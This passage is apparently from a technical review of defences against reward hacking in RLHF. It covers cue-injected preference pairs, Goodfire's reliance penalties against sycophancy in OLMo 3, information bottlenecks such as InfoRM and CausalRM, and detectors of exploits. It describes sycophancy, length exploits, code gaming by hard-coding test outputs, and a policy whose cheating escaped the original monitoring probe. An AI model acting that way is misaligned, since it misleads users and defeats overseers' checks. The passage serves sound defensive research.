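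GPT-4o then inserted each cue into rejected answers, and a second call checked that the cue was present and that the chosen answer was still better. Between 528 and 811 pairs per reward model survived. He and colleagues mixed these with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs and fine-tuned the reward model on the mixture. The control model trained on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. Each cell gives accuracy before fine-tuning, with ordinary data only, and with the mixture:

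| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench (general ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

The control, training on ordinary data alone, produced 60–71% of the gain on RewardHackBench, a set of pairs that tests for reward hacking. Without this control, the method would look much stronger. The cue-injected pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where they accounted for most of the gain in FsfairX and RM-Mistral. They added less than half a point on either test in the Skywork model, which was the strongest to begin with.

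The control doesn't test whether the explainer was useful, because it contains no rewritten answers. Padding and polished language closely resemble two of the cues that Bharadwaj and colleagues identified without an explainer. Inserting their five cues into the same number of answers, with the same checks, would show whether using the explainer to find cues helps. The new pairs also always put the cue in the losing answer, which could teach a reward model to penalise uncertainty ranges even when they are informative.

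### Controls for data chosen from internals

CART's augmentation formula requires writing text that activates a circuit an analysis has identified as weak, and none of these studies does this. SAFER examines a reward model's internals but only selects among existing pairs, while RewardExplainer creates new pairs without examining the model's internals.

A study that did both would need several comparison sets of the same size, each used to train the same starting model:

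| Comparison set | What a better result than this would show |
|---|---|
| Random ordinary pairs | The gain isn't just from extra training |
| Pairs the reward model gets wrong or scores almost equally | The internals add information beyond the scores |
| Pairs rewritten to contain cues from a standard list | Locating the weakness helped, beyond the rewriting itself |
| Pairs written to activate random components | The chosen component matters |
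| RRM or CROME pairs | The analysis is worth doing at all |

The same language model should write all the new text, and all the labels should come from the same source. Otherwise a better writer or labeller could explain the gain. The study should repeat each training run several times, because the selection methods in SAFER's removal test differed by only a point or two. The comparison should also include an edit to the reward head, because BiasReducer did better on average than retraining with an adaptation of RRM.

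After retraining, the researcher should check whether the targeted component has changed. If accuracy improved but the component still affects the score as before, the new data worked for some other reason. As with edits to the reward head, the test pairs should include cases where the suspect cue accompanies the better answer.

Planting a fault in the training data would make the test cleaner. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in their training data, then showed that best-of-N selection picked answers with this prefix less often when it used RRM than when it used an ordinary reward model. The same set-up could test an internal method if the analyst isn't told what was planted. The analyst would have to find the component that responds to the prefix, then use that finding to write data that removes the preference more completely than the same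 number of RRM pairs.

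## Penalising reliance on a known concept during training

Retraining on better pairs requires someone to find or write pairs that work against the bias. A developer can instead keep the same data and add a term to the training loss that grows when the score depends on an unwanted concept. Fel, Kowal and colleagues developed such penalties at Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, published in November 2026, reports tests of the penalties on image classifiers and language models.

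### Representing a concept and relying on it

A network can represent a concept without relying on it for its output. Fel and colleagues give the example of a reward model that detects when an answer agrees with the user but doesn't prefer the answer for that reason. The penalty applies only to reliance on the concept, whereas CART's variance penalty is lowest when a circuit carries no information about rare inputs.

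To measure reliance, the method splits the network at a chosen layer. The lower part produces a hidden state z, and the upper part turns z into a single number s(z), such as a reward. If v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, training minimises

L = L_task + λ · average of ν(z, v)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and ν measures how much s depends on the concept. Two of the options are

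Gradient: ν = ∇s(z) · v

Gradient times input: ν = ( ∇s(z) · v ) ( z · v )

The first is the rate at which the score changes as z moves along v. The second is this rate multiplied by the amount of the concept present. Other versions change z and measure how much the score changes. The noise penalty shifts z a random distance along v, and the shuffle penalty replaces the value of z · v with that of another example.

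For a linear reward head the gradient is simply w_r. In an invented model with two-dimensional hidden states, the first number tracks quality and the second tracks agreement with the user, so v = (0, 1). Three answers have the hidden states (1.0, 0), (0.8, 1) and (0.5, 2). The table gives their scores and the average penalties, before multiplying by λ, for three possible heads:

| Head | Corrects the user | Partly agrees | Fully agrees | Gradient penalty | Gradient-times-input penalty |
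|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| (2, 0.5) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The second penalty is always 1.67 times the first, because 1.67 is the average of (z · v)² over the three answers. With fixed hidden states and a linear readout, the penalties differ only by a constant factor like this one, which changing λ can offset. Fel and colleagues prove that if some readout minimises the task loss without using the concept, any positive λ leads to such a readout. If the concept helps to predict the labels, as agreement would if annotators liked it, λ sets the trade-off between minimising the task loss and avoiding the concept.

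A very large λ makes the head perpendicular to v, as null-space projection does, but training can also readjust the other weights to fit the data. The two penalties stop being equivalent once the lower layers train as well, because the network can then also lower the gradient-times-input penalty by producing hidden states in which z · v is close to zero.

### How ordinary-looking data made OLMo 3 sycophantic

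The main language-model test targets sycophantic agreement, a bias that researchers have been unable to locate in individual training examples. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open language model from AllenAI. They challenged the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly, with replies ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

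For 125,000 of the roughly 260,000 DPO pairs, AllenAI took the chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. On the same test, the larger model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training on them with the labels reversed produced a rate of 0.6%.

Blank and colleagues explain this through DPO's implicit reward. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

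r(y) = log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y. This reward favours whatever the larger model is more likely to write, which includes giving in to a user. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. The argument should also apply to a separate reward model trained on such pairs, but Blank and colleagues didn't train one.

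The pairs themselves look harmless. Only 11 contain a user correcting a fact, and none shows an assistant abandoning a correct answer. A language model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When Fel and colleagues asked a judge to look for sycophancy, it flagged less than 1% of the data and flagged more rejected answers than chosen ones.

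Removing suspicious pairs therefore has little effect. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a method that ranks DPO pairs by their link to an unwanted behaviour, removes the top 30,000 or swaps their labels, and retrains the model. Blank and colleagues report that removal eliminated 63% of the behaviour the method was designed for. But when they ranked pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers' hidden states matched a sycophancy direction, removing as many as 60,000 barely changed the sycophancy rate. Fel and colleagues removed 30,000 pairs using a more effective direction and found a small but statistically significant reduction.

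Blank and colleagues also found that about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen models are enough to produce the full effect. Removing 30,000 pairs could work only if those pairs carried far more of the signal than the rest.

### Adding the penalty to DPO

Fel and colleagues left the data unchanged and penalised the preference margin, the difference between DPO's implicit rewards for the chosen and rejected answers. They built the sycophancy direction from the model before DPO by comparing replies that gave in to a challenge with those that did not. Steering with the best version of this direction varied the share of changed answers from 0% to 90%.

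In the most fully documented run, the model trained for one pass through 124,942 pairs, or 975 steps. The gradient-times-input penalty acted on the hidden states after layer 17 of 32, with λ = 0.3, and the researchers re-estimated the direction every ten steps. The pairs were single-turn, so the penalty acted on ordinary answers to ordinary requests, yet it changed how the model responded to a challenge in a second turn.

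The aim was to keep sycophancy at its level before DPO while gaining everything else that DPO teaches. The results for the seven-billion-parameter model were:

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Penalises reliance on the direction | Almost reached both goals |
| Preventative steering | Adds the direction to hidden states during training only | Partial success |
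| Noise and shuffle penalties | Penalise reliance, measured by changing z | Failed |
| Reward shaping | Penalises individual answers that seem sycophantic | Failed |
| Data filtering | Removes pairs that seem sycophantic | Failed |
| Inoculation prompting | Asks for the behaviour in the training prompts, so that the weights need not learn it | Failed |

The failed methods gave about the same trade-off as a lower learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less from DPO overall. With the gradient-times-input penalty, the average score across six benchmarks stayed close to that of ordinary DPO.

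The penalty also worked on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, and a search over λ between 0.1 and 1 was enough at every size. The evidence is weakest for the largest model, because DPO had raised its sycophancy less and the uncertainty is large relative to that increase.

Fel and colleagues suspect that filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting failed because these methods need visible examples of the behaviour. That doesn't explain why the noise and shuffle penalties failed. Both measure reliance on the same direction as the penalty that worked, and with a linear readout all three have the same optimum.

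The researchers also replaced blocks of layers in the ordinary DPO model with those from the penalised model. Replacing five consecutive layers ending at or just above the penalty layer recovered up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, while replacing single layers above the penalty layer recovered none. The penalty therefore seems to have worked mainly by changing what the lower layers write into the hidden state, with little change in how the upper layers read it. Penalising gradient times input can change the lower layers directly through the factor z · v. Blocking the gradient through that factor would show whether it was responsible.

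Preventative steering uses the same direction indirectly. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) explains it for ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers. If the researcher adds the sycophancy direction to the model's activations during training, the weights need to change less to fit those answers, so the model is less sycophantic once the researcher stops adding it. Subtracting the direction during training has the opposite effect. Preventative steering wouldn't work at the last hidden state of a standard reward model, because adding the same vector to both answers' hidden states leaves the difference between their scores unchanged.

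The sycophancy measure counts only switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. A model that never changed its mind would score a perfect 0%, even if it ignored users who were right. Fein and colleagues' projection had this side effect, so the penalised model also needs to be tested on cases where its first answer is wrong and the user corrects it.

Changing the training pairs may be a simpler remedy for this particular problem. The other large group of OLMo 3 pairs came from 23 models, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better and worse answers. Training on those pairs alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. Blank and colleagues recommend taking chosen and rejected answers from models with similar sycophancy rates. A penalty is more useful when a developer can't replace the data or doesn't know which difference between the two models caused the problem.

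### Separate reward models

The OLMo experiment changes DPO's implicit reward, which is part of the policy. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of a reliance penalty on a separate reward model. Fel and colleagues use reward models only as an example.

Two related methods, the probe penalty from Papadatos and Freedman and BiasReducer from Liu and colleagues, correct a reward model after it has been trained. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) trains a second network to recover irrelevant information about the prompt from the reward model's internal representation, while the reward model learns to make this impossible. Because that method removes the information itself, it would be a poor way to reduce reliance on agreement, which a reward model may need to recognise in order to judge it.

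*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits a reward model's representation into factors during training. On maths answers, the resulting model's average reward hardly varied with length (a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups), while ordinary reward models clearly penalised longer answers. To test for sycophancy, the researchers put the same sycophantic phrase before 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. This set-up would also suit a test of a reliance penalty, because the experimenter knows the unwanted cue and how strongly it correlates with being chosen.

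At a reward model's last hidden state, the gradient penalty is λ(w_r · v)², which adds almost no computation. Applying the penalty at an earlier layer requires differentiating a gradient, which takes a second backward pass. Either way, the lower layers keep training and can change where the concept appears.

### How a penalised concept can persist

Fel and colleagues studied this problem with photographs of birds, where they could fully control the unwanted cue, the background. In their 2,066 training images, every land bird appeared on a land background and every water bird on a water background, so a classifier could do equally well using either the bird or the background. The test images showed each bird on both types of background. The researchers estimated the background direction from 64 other birds, each also shown on both.

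The measure was worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst. The image model DINOv2 reached 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with penalties at the last layer. The penalty supplied information that the training labels lacked, but the researchers still needed a few paired images to find the direction.

With the penalised direction fixed, the network began to represent the background along a different direction. The readout had become insensitive to the old direction, but the lower layers supplied the same information through the new one.

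A simplified linear model shows why this starts immediately. Suppose the best predictor gives the concept a weight of β, and a researcher projects its direction out of the hidden state. The prediction error now varies with the concept, so training can reduce the error by bringing the concept back. The first training step, of size η, restores a weight of

η ‖Pw‖² β

where Pw is the part of the readout's weight vector that the projection leaves in place. With η = 0.01, ‖Pw‖² = 1 and β = 2, one step restores 0.02, or 1% of the original weight. The rate doesn't depend on how much of the concept remains, so even a perfect removal doesn't delay the return.

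For this reason, the researcher has to keep re-estimating the direction on the current network. In one series of bird experiments, re-estimating it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95% after the first update, and accuracy stayed high. With 5,000 steps between updates, the classifier's reliance on the background grew back each time. The right interval depends partly on the learning rate, since the concept's direction changes faster when the learning rate is higher.

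The concept can also disappear from the layer. The hidden states for land and water backgrounds stayed separate under the gradient penalty but merged under gradient times input, after which even a new nonlinear probe could not identify the background. Scaling the gradient through z · v controlled this effect. The background stayed readable until the scale passed a critical value, at which point the original detector abruptly stopped working. Losing the background may not matter, but a reward model that no longer represents agreement can't distinguish justified agreement from flattery.

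The third possibility is a nonlinear form that no linear probe can read. Let x be +1 when an answer agrees with the user and −1 when it disagrees, and let c be +1 for maths questions and −1 for the rest, with all four combinations equally common. A network could store the product x · c. Its average is zero for both agreeing and disagreeing answers, so the difference of means is zero. A later layer with access to c can recover x by multiplying by c again, because c² = 1.

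LEACE, which removes all linearly readable information about a concept, had a similar effect when applied at a middle layer of the bird classifier. A new linear probe at that layer detected the background with an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again. The reliance penalties didn't have this effect at the same layer, where the original detector kept an AUC of at least 0.98.

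Re-estimating the direction very often can encourage the network to encode the concept nonlinearly. In a small artificial network, the researchers projected the concept out and re-estimated its direction every ten steps or fewer. Linear probes then found almost no trace of the concept, yet accuracy was 80%, close to the 80.6% possible with the concept and well above the 65.2% possible without it. With 20 steps or more between estimates, the network rebuilt a linear version each time.

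A linear reward head can't decode such a product, so penalising the last hidden state avoids the problem. But in the artificial network, repeatedly projecting out the concept before a linear readout reduced accuracy to 50%. The concept kept reappearing along directions that the readout used for useful features, so each projection removed some of those features too. Fel and colleagues used projection in this test, and a milder penalty might do less damage.

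### Levels of monitoring

Because a concept can persist in these ways, a claim that it is gone means little without saying which detector failed to find it. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels:

| Level | Detector | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original direction | A concept that is still readable in the old way |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | A concept that has moved to another direction |
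| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | A concept stored in nonlinear form |
| 4 | A probe at a different layer | A concept missing here but readable elsewhere |
| 5 | A different model | A concept visible in the text, whether or not the trained network represents it |

In the sycophancy experiment, the original direction's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931 during training. Its misrankings rose from about 2 to about 7 in every 100 comparisons between a reply that gave in and one that held firm. A newly fitted linear probe still ranked every pair correctly, so the concept had partly moved, and level 2 was enough to find it.

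The perfect score is less impressive because the test was easy. The researchers wrote five templates for replies that give in, such as "I stand corrected", and five for replies that hold firm, such as one beginning "I disagree", then used the same ten to fit the probe and to test it. A probe could therefore score perfectly by recognising the wording, even if the network had changed how it represents the decision to give in. Replies that the penalised model wrote itself would make a harder test.

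Some researchers object to this kind of training altogether. A LessWrong post, *goodfire and training on interpretability*, repeats the warning that optimising against an interpretability tool eventually degrades the tool, because the network learns to do the same thing in a form the tool can't detect. Its author is unsure whether Goodfire's approach avoids this.

One of Fel and colleagues' own experiments partly supports the objection. They trained a policy on number puzzles with a penalty based on a probe's reading for cheating. When the training gradient passed through that reading, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, although a new linear probe reached at least 97%. When the reading affected only the reward, the original probe stayed 87–90% accurate. Gradient times input also sends a gradient through a detector's reading, since z · v is what a level-1 monitor measures.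 A developer who uses this method should therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and fit new probes to them as training proceeds.

### The best detector can be the wrong direction to penalise

A reliance penalty needs the direction in which the hidden state moves when a concept changes. This can be very different from the direction a probe is trained to find, which is the one that best separates examples with the concept from examples without it.

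Suppose agreement adds an amount a to the first of two numbers in a hidden state, and an unrelated property, n, adds the same amount to both:

z = ( a + n, n )

Subtracting the second number in the hidden state (a + n, n) from the first gives exactly a, so the perfect detector points along (1, −1). Changing a moves the hidden state along (1, 0). A reward head of (1, 1) gives a score of a + 2n, which relies on agreement. Its dot product with the detector is 1 − 1 = 0, so a gradient penalty on the detector direction is zero despite this reliance. A penalty along (1, 0) is nonzero and pushes the head towards (0, 1), whose score is n alone.

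In general, the best linear detector is proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. It gives less weight to directions in which the hidden state varies for other reasons, including some that the score may use. The difference between the mean hidden states of examples with and without the concept recovers v, provided the two sets are otherwise balanced.

The choice of direction greatly affected the results of the bird experiment. With the image model's hidden states fixed, penalising the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%. Penalising the direction of a logistic-regression probe gave about 80%, and using a least-squares probe gave 61–63%.

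Unlike a reliance penalty, subtracting a probe's reading from the reward, as Papadatos and Freedman do, requires a good detector. In the same example, the original score is a + 2n and the detector reads a, so subtraction leaves 2n and removes the reliance completely. A developer who already has an accurate sycophancy probe could use it for this correction, but would need to compute a difference of means from balanced pairs before adding a reliance penalty.

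## Bottlenecks and exploit detectors built on the hidden state

A reliance penalty requires a direction for the unwanted concept, so it cannot protect against a bias that nobody has identified. Some methods are designed to avoid this limitation by restricting the information that reaches the reward head, or by training a second network to recognise suspicious answers from the reward model's hidden state.

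### Compressing the hidden state

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, put a narrow, noisy layer, known as an information bottleneck, between the language model and the score. An encoder turns the last hidden state into a probability distribution over a much shorter vector, usually 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network computes the score from a sample. They call this reward model InfoRM. Its objective is

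maximise I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where X is the pair of answers, S is their compressed version and Y is the human choice. I stands for mutual information. The first term is high when S predicts the choice, and the second charges for anything else that S retains about the answers.

Nobody can compute these terms exactly for a large network, so training instead minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus β times the KL divergence between each answer's distribution and a standard normal one. (This β is separate from the coefficient on the policy's KL penalty.) A number in the compressed vector adds nothing to the divergence if it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every answer, but then it carries no information about the answer.

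Suppose every pair contains a long answer and a short one, and one number in the vector records which is which, with a mean of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The divergence is about 0.82 per answer, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.16 per pair. If the longer answer wins 55% of comparisons, knowing the length lowers the average preference loss by only 0.005, which is less than the penalty, so training removes the number. At 80%, the reduction is 0.19, which is more than the penalty, so the number stays.

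The bottleneck therefore removes cues that predict the labels poorly, whether or not people would endorse them, so a strong length bias can remain. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also argues that general compression can't guarantee that any particular bias is removed.

The benchmark results fit this. Across four base models, InfoRM beat an ordinary reward model by 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench, but by only 0.4 to 1.2 points on RM-Bench, which directly tests whether style outweighs correctness in a model's scores.

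### Outliers as a warning signal

The first paper on the method, *InfoRM* (2024), reported that over-optimisation goes along with outliers in the compressed space. Miao and colleagues now measure this with the Mahalanobis distance:

D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

Here, s is an answer's compressed vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for answers the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. The distance measures how unusual an answer is, given how much those earlier answers vary in each direction.

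In an invented two-dimensional example, ordinary answers centre on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first coordinate, 0.5 in the second and no correlation. An answer at (3, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 3 / 2 = 1.5. An answer at (0, 2) is closer to the centre in straight-line distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is 2 / 0.5 = 4. If ordinary answers follow a normal distribution, about 32% of them have a Mahalanobis distance of at least 1.5, and only 0.03% have one of at least 4.

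Miao and colleagues flag an answer as an outlier when this share is below 1%. The outlier proportion is the fraction of a policy's answers that they flag. When they trained policies against an ordinary reward model, the proportion stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Answers that GPT-4 separately labelled as hacked were outliers across four language models and 15 datasets.

However, GPT-4 checked only for severe repetition, needless caution and straying off topic. These faults are conspicuous, and they don't include flattery or confident falsehoods. If the original policy already flattered users, the detector would not treat flattery as an outlier. It might also flag a policy that had learned to write much better answers, because those answers could differ from its old ones. Measuring the outlier proportion for answers from a much stronger model would be a simple way to test this.

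The signal also depends on the bottleneck. In the hidden space of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably match the hacked answers, so a developer can't simply apply the measure to an existing reward model.

### Policies trained with InfoRM

The distance can also act as a penalty during policy training, where the policy maximises r − γD. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with policies trained on a standard reward model with a KL penalty. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons won and lost, and the rest were ties:

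| Language model | Helpfulness prompts, InfoRM | Harmlessness prompts, InfoRM | Helpfulness prompts, with distance penalty | Harmlessness prompts, with distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 76.1 / 8.8 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 64.8 / 11.3 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
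| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 71.2 / 6.9 | 42.1 / 18.8 |

InfoRM won easily on helpfulness prompts. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM without the distance penalty lost more often than it won with two of the four models. Adding the penalty reversed this. The distance penalty also beat a KL penalty applied to InfoRM, by a wide margin on helpfulness prompts and a narrow one on harmlessness prompts.

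Miao and colleagues prove that the distance penalty amounts to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which optimises the lowest score that any plausible reward model would give. The proof assumes a linear reward and preference data drawn from the original policy. InfoRM's scoring network isn't linear, and in the experiments the original policy learned from ShareGPT conversations while the preference pairs came from Anthropic, so the proof is better read as a motivation for the penalty than as a guarantee.

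The outlier proportion was also useful for early stopping. With Llama2-7B and a standard reward model, using it to decide when to stop training produced a better policy than a KL penalty did, though computing it still requires training InfoRM.

In an outside test reported in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, a policy trained on maths with InfoRM answered 48.0% of questions correctly, compared with 67.8% for a policy trained with a standard reward model and 66.9% before reinforcement learning. The InfoRM policy had started to write truncated solutions without the boxed final answer that the grader looked for. InfoRM's ranking accuracy was only slightly lower than the standard model's (66.1% against 67.9%), so it gave little indication of the drop.

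The bottleneck may have been too tight for this task. The researchers used the recommended β of 0.1, but their own method, which contains a similar bottleneck, already lost accuracy at a weight of 0.01. They don't report whether the outlier proportion would have caught the truncated answers.

### What compression removed

A developer can't tell from benchmark scores which information a bottleneck has discarded. Liu and Shukla looked for it directly in *Compression at a Cost*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. They studied reward models trained on safety preferences with bottlenecks of different strengths, and trained one SAE on the representation just before the bottleneck and another on the representation just after it.

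The spurious features disappeared, and the features relevant to safety remained but became weaker. Standard reward models had a higher average score on RewardBench than the best bottleneck model, so the compression also reduced general ability. Liu and Shukla describe the compressed models as specialised safety auditors that judge general preferences less well.

This is the clearest case so far of researchers using interpretability to check a regulariser. RewardBench alone would have shown the loss, but not that safety features had faded along with the spurious ones. The spurious features may still be present, because the second SAE might have failed to learn them. Adding a spurious cue to an answer and rescoring it would show whether the model still responds to that cue.

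The RewardBench result also conflicts with the gains Miao and colleagues found, possibly because they trained on helpfulness data as well as harmlessness data.

Liu and Shukla present an analysis, not a change to the training method, and as of December 2026 no one seems to have published a method based on it. One obvious method would be to inspect the features at different values of β and choose the weakest compression that removes the spurious ones. It is an open question whether that setting would preserve the safety features.

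### Splitting the representation in two

CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, gives unwanted information somewhere to go. An encoder turns the hidden state h into two vectors: z_c, with 128 numbers, which should hold whatever determines human preference, and z_n, with 512 numbers, which should hold the rest. A linear reward head reads only z_c. Training minimises

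L_pref + λ₁ KL_c + λ₂ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ₃ KL_n − λ₄ L_adv

L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the two KL terms compress the two vectors, as in InfoRM. The squared term requires the vectors together to reconstruct the hidden state as ĥ, which stops the encoder from discarding most of it.

L_adv is the loss of an adversary, a second linear head trained to predict the human choice from z_n. The encoder receives the gradient of this loss with its sign flipped, so it learns to raise the loss. If training succeeds, z_n contains nothing that helps predict preferences.

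This reasoning has a gap. When annotators often choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the adversary pushes it out of z_n. The reconstruction term then favours storing length in z_c, where the reward head can use it, and only the compression of z_c counteracts this. The paper includes a theorem that the right split can be recovered, but under conditions that ordinary preference data may not meet.

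CausalRM nonetheless did well in the tests. When the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" was planted mostly in chosen answers, its ranking accuracy on similar data fell by 1.7 points, compared with 4.0 for InfoRM and 11.4 for a standard reward model. This experiment measures resistance to a stock opening more than resistance to sycophancy.

The researchers also changed the final boxed answer in maths solutions to check that the score still responds to what matters. CausalRM's score changed more, and more consistently, than those of the other reward models. The length test can't check this, because a model that gave every response the same score would pass it. The policy trained on CausalRM reached 74.0% on the maths questions, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained on the standard reward model.

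It is less clear that the split caused the gains. Removing the adversary lowered maths ranking accuracy by 3.1 points, while removing both compression terms lowered it by 9.7. The paper reports identical accuracies for the version with no split and the InfoRM baseline, whose compression weight was 100 times CausalRM's. If those are the same runs, the comparison with CausalRM changes the strength of the bottleneck as well as the split. Probing each vector for length would test the split more directly.

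### A detector that lowers the reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model as it is and train a separate detector on its last hidden state. The detector learns from answers that people preferred and from high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model. For a new answer, it estimates the probability A that the high score is deserved. Policy training then uses

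R′ = R · A^γ

With γ = 2, an answer that scores 0.9 keeps a reward of about 0.73 if A is 0.9, but only 0.04 if A is 0.2. The formula needs positive scores because it would raise the reward of a suspicious answer with a negative score. For example, a score of −2 with an A of 0.2 would rise to −0.08. Reward scores have no natural zero, so a developer has to fix a positive scale first.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Retrained" means a reward model trained further on the same exploit examples, followed by ordinary policy training:

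| Measure | Before RL | No defence | KL penalty | InfoRM | Retrained | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 43.7 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 65.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 206 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming rate (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 43.7 | 36.1 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Coding problems solved (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

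Code gaming means passing the visible tests without solving the problem, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs. The policy trained with the detector had the lowest rate of every exploit among the trained policies and kept almost all of the gain in helpfulness. The comparison with retraining matters most because both methods used the same examples. As in the OLMo 3 experiments, the sycophancy test covers only cases where the policy's first answer is correct and the user objects.

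The reward model's hidden states evidently contain information that its score doesn't use. Among high-scoring answers, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the detector's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. GPT-4, reading only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34, but it was at a disadvantage because it had only a prompt, while the detector had trained on such exploits. A classifier trained on the text of the same answers would show whether the hidden state is needed.

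The detector's accuracy is uncertain. Beigi and colleagues report error rates of 4% to 9%, which for length exploits would imply an AUC of at least 0.89, but they also report an AUC of 0.79 for a length detector tested on length exploits. The two figures must come from different sets of answers, and the lower one is the safer estimate of accuracy on unfamiliar data.

### Transfer between kinds of exploit

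Beigi and colleagues also trained detectors on one kind of exploit and used them against the others:

| Detector trained on | Sycophancy rate (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 72.4 | 347 | 61.3 |
| Sycophancy | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| Length | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| Code gaming | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |
| All three | 39.2 | 165 | 21.4 |

A detector for sycophancy works nearly as well against length exploits as a dedicated one, and a detector for length exploits works nearly as well against sycophancy. The two detectors had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77 when tested on each other's exploits. Transfer to or from code gaming was weaker, with AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.62. The modest protection in those cases may have little to do with recognising exploits, since an ordinary KL penalty reduced code gaming to 47.9% in the main experiment with Llama-2-7B.

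Exploits also spread between domains. After a model was trained only to game coding tests, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%.

The overlap between length and sycophancy could mean that the reward model represents the two exploits similarly, or that sycophantic answers in the training set were long and both detectors partly measure length. Testing the sycophancy detector on short flattering answers and long honest ones would separate these explanations. In either case, repairing one of these biases may change the other.

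### Flagging a failure and explaining it

A detector can only recognise exploits that resemble its training examples, and Beigi and colleagues freeze theirs before the final policy training. The reward model is frozen too, so the policy can't rearrange the reward model's hidden states in the way that the networks in Fel and colleagues' bird experiments rearranged their own. But the policy can still learn to produce text that gets both a high score and a high A, because its reward is now the product of the two.

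Faults in the preference data are even harder to detect. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures that align with human preferences or come from flawed labels. If annotators consistently chose confident answers over accurate ones, the detector would learn to treat confidence as a sign of a genuine answer.

Neither the outlier measure nor the detector explains a failure. The Mahalanobis distance shows that an answer is unusual, and a researcher could work out which directions contribute most, but the numbers in InfoRM's compressed vector aren't labeled with what they represent. The detector is a nonlinear network that returns a single probability. A developer who sees a flagged answer doesn't know whether the problem is its length, its tone or a false claim.

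The flags could still make an explanation easier to find. A researcher could pair flagged answers with unflagged ones that have the same score, compare their SAE features, and edit the text to test whichever feature differs most. Once a person has confirmed that the flagged answers are worse, they could also be used in repairs such as HARVE, which start from a reward model's mistakes.

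## Combining reward models that fail differently

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, so an answer that one model overrates may still get a low combined score. This doesn't require identifying a bias or collecting examples of known exploits, but it works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

### What averaging removes

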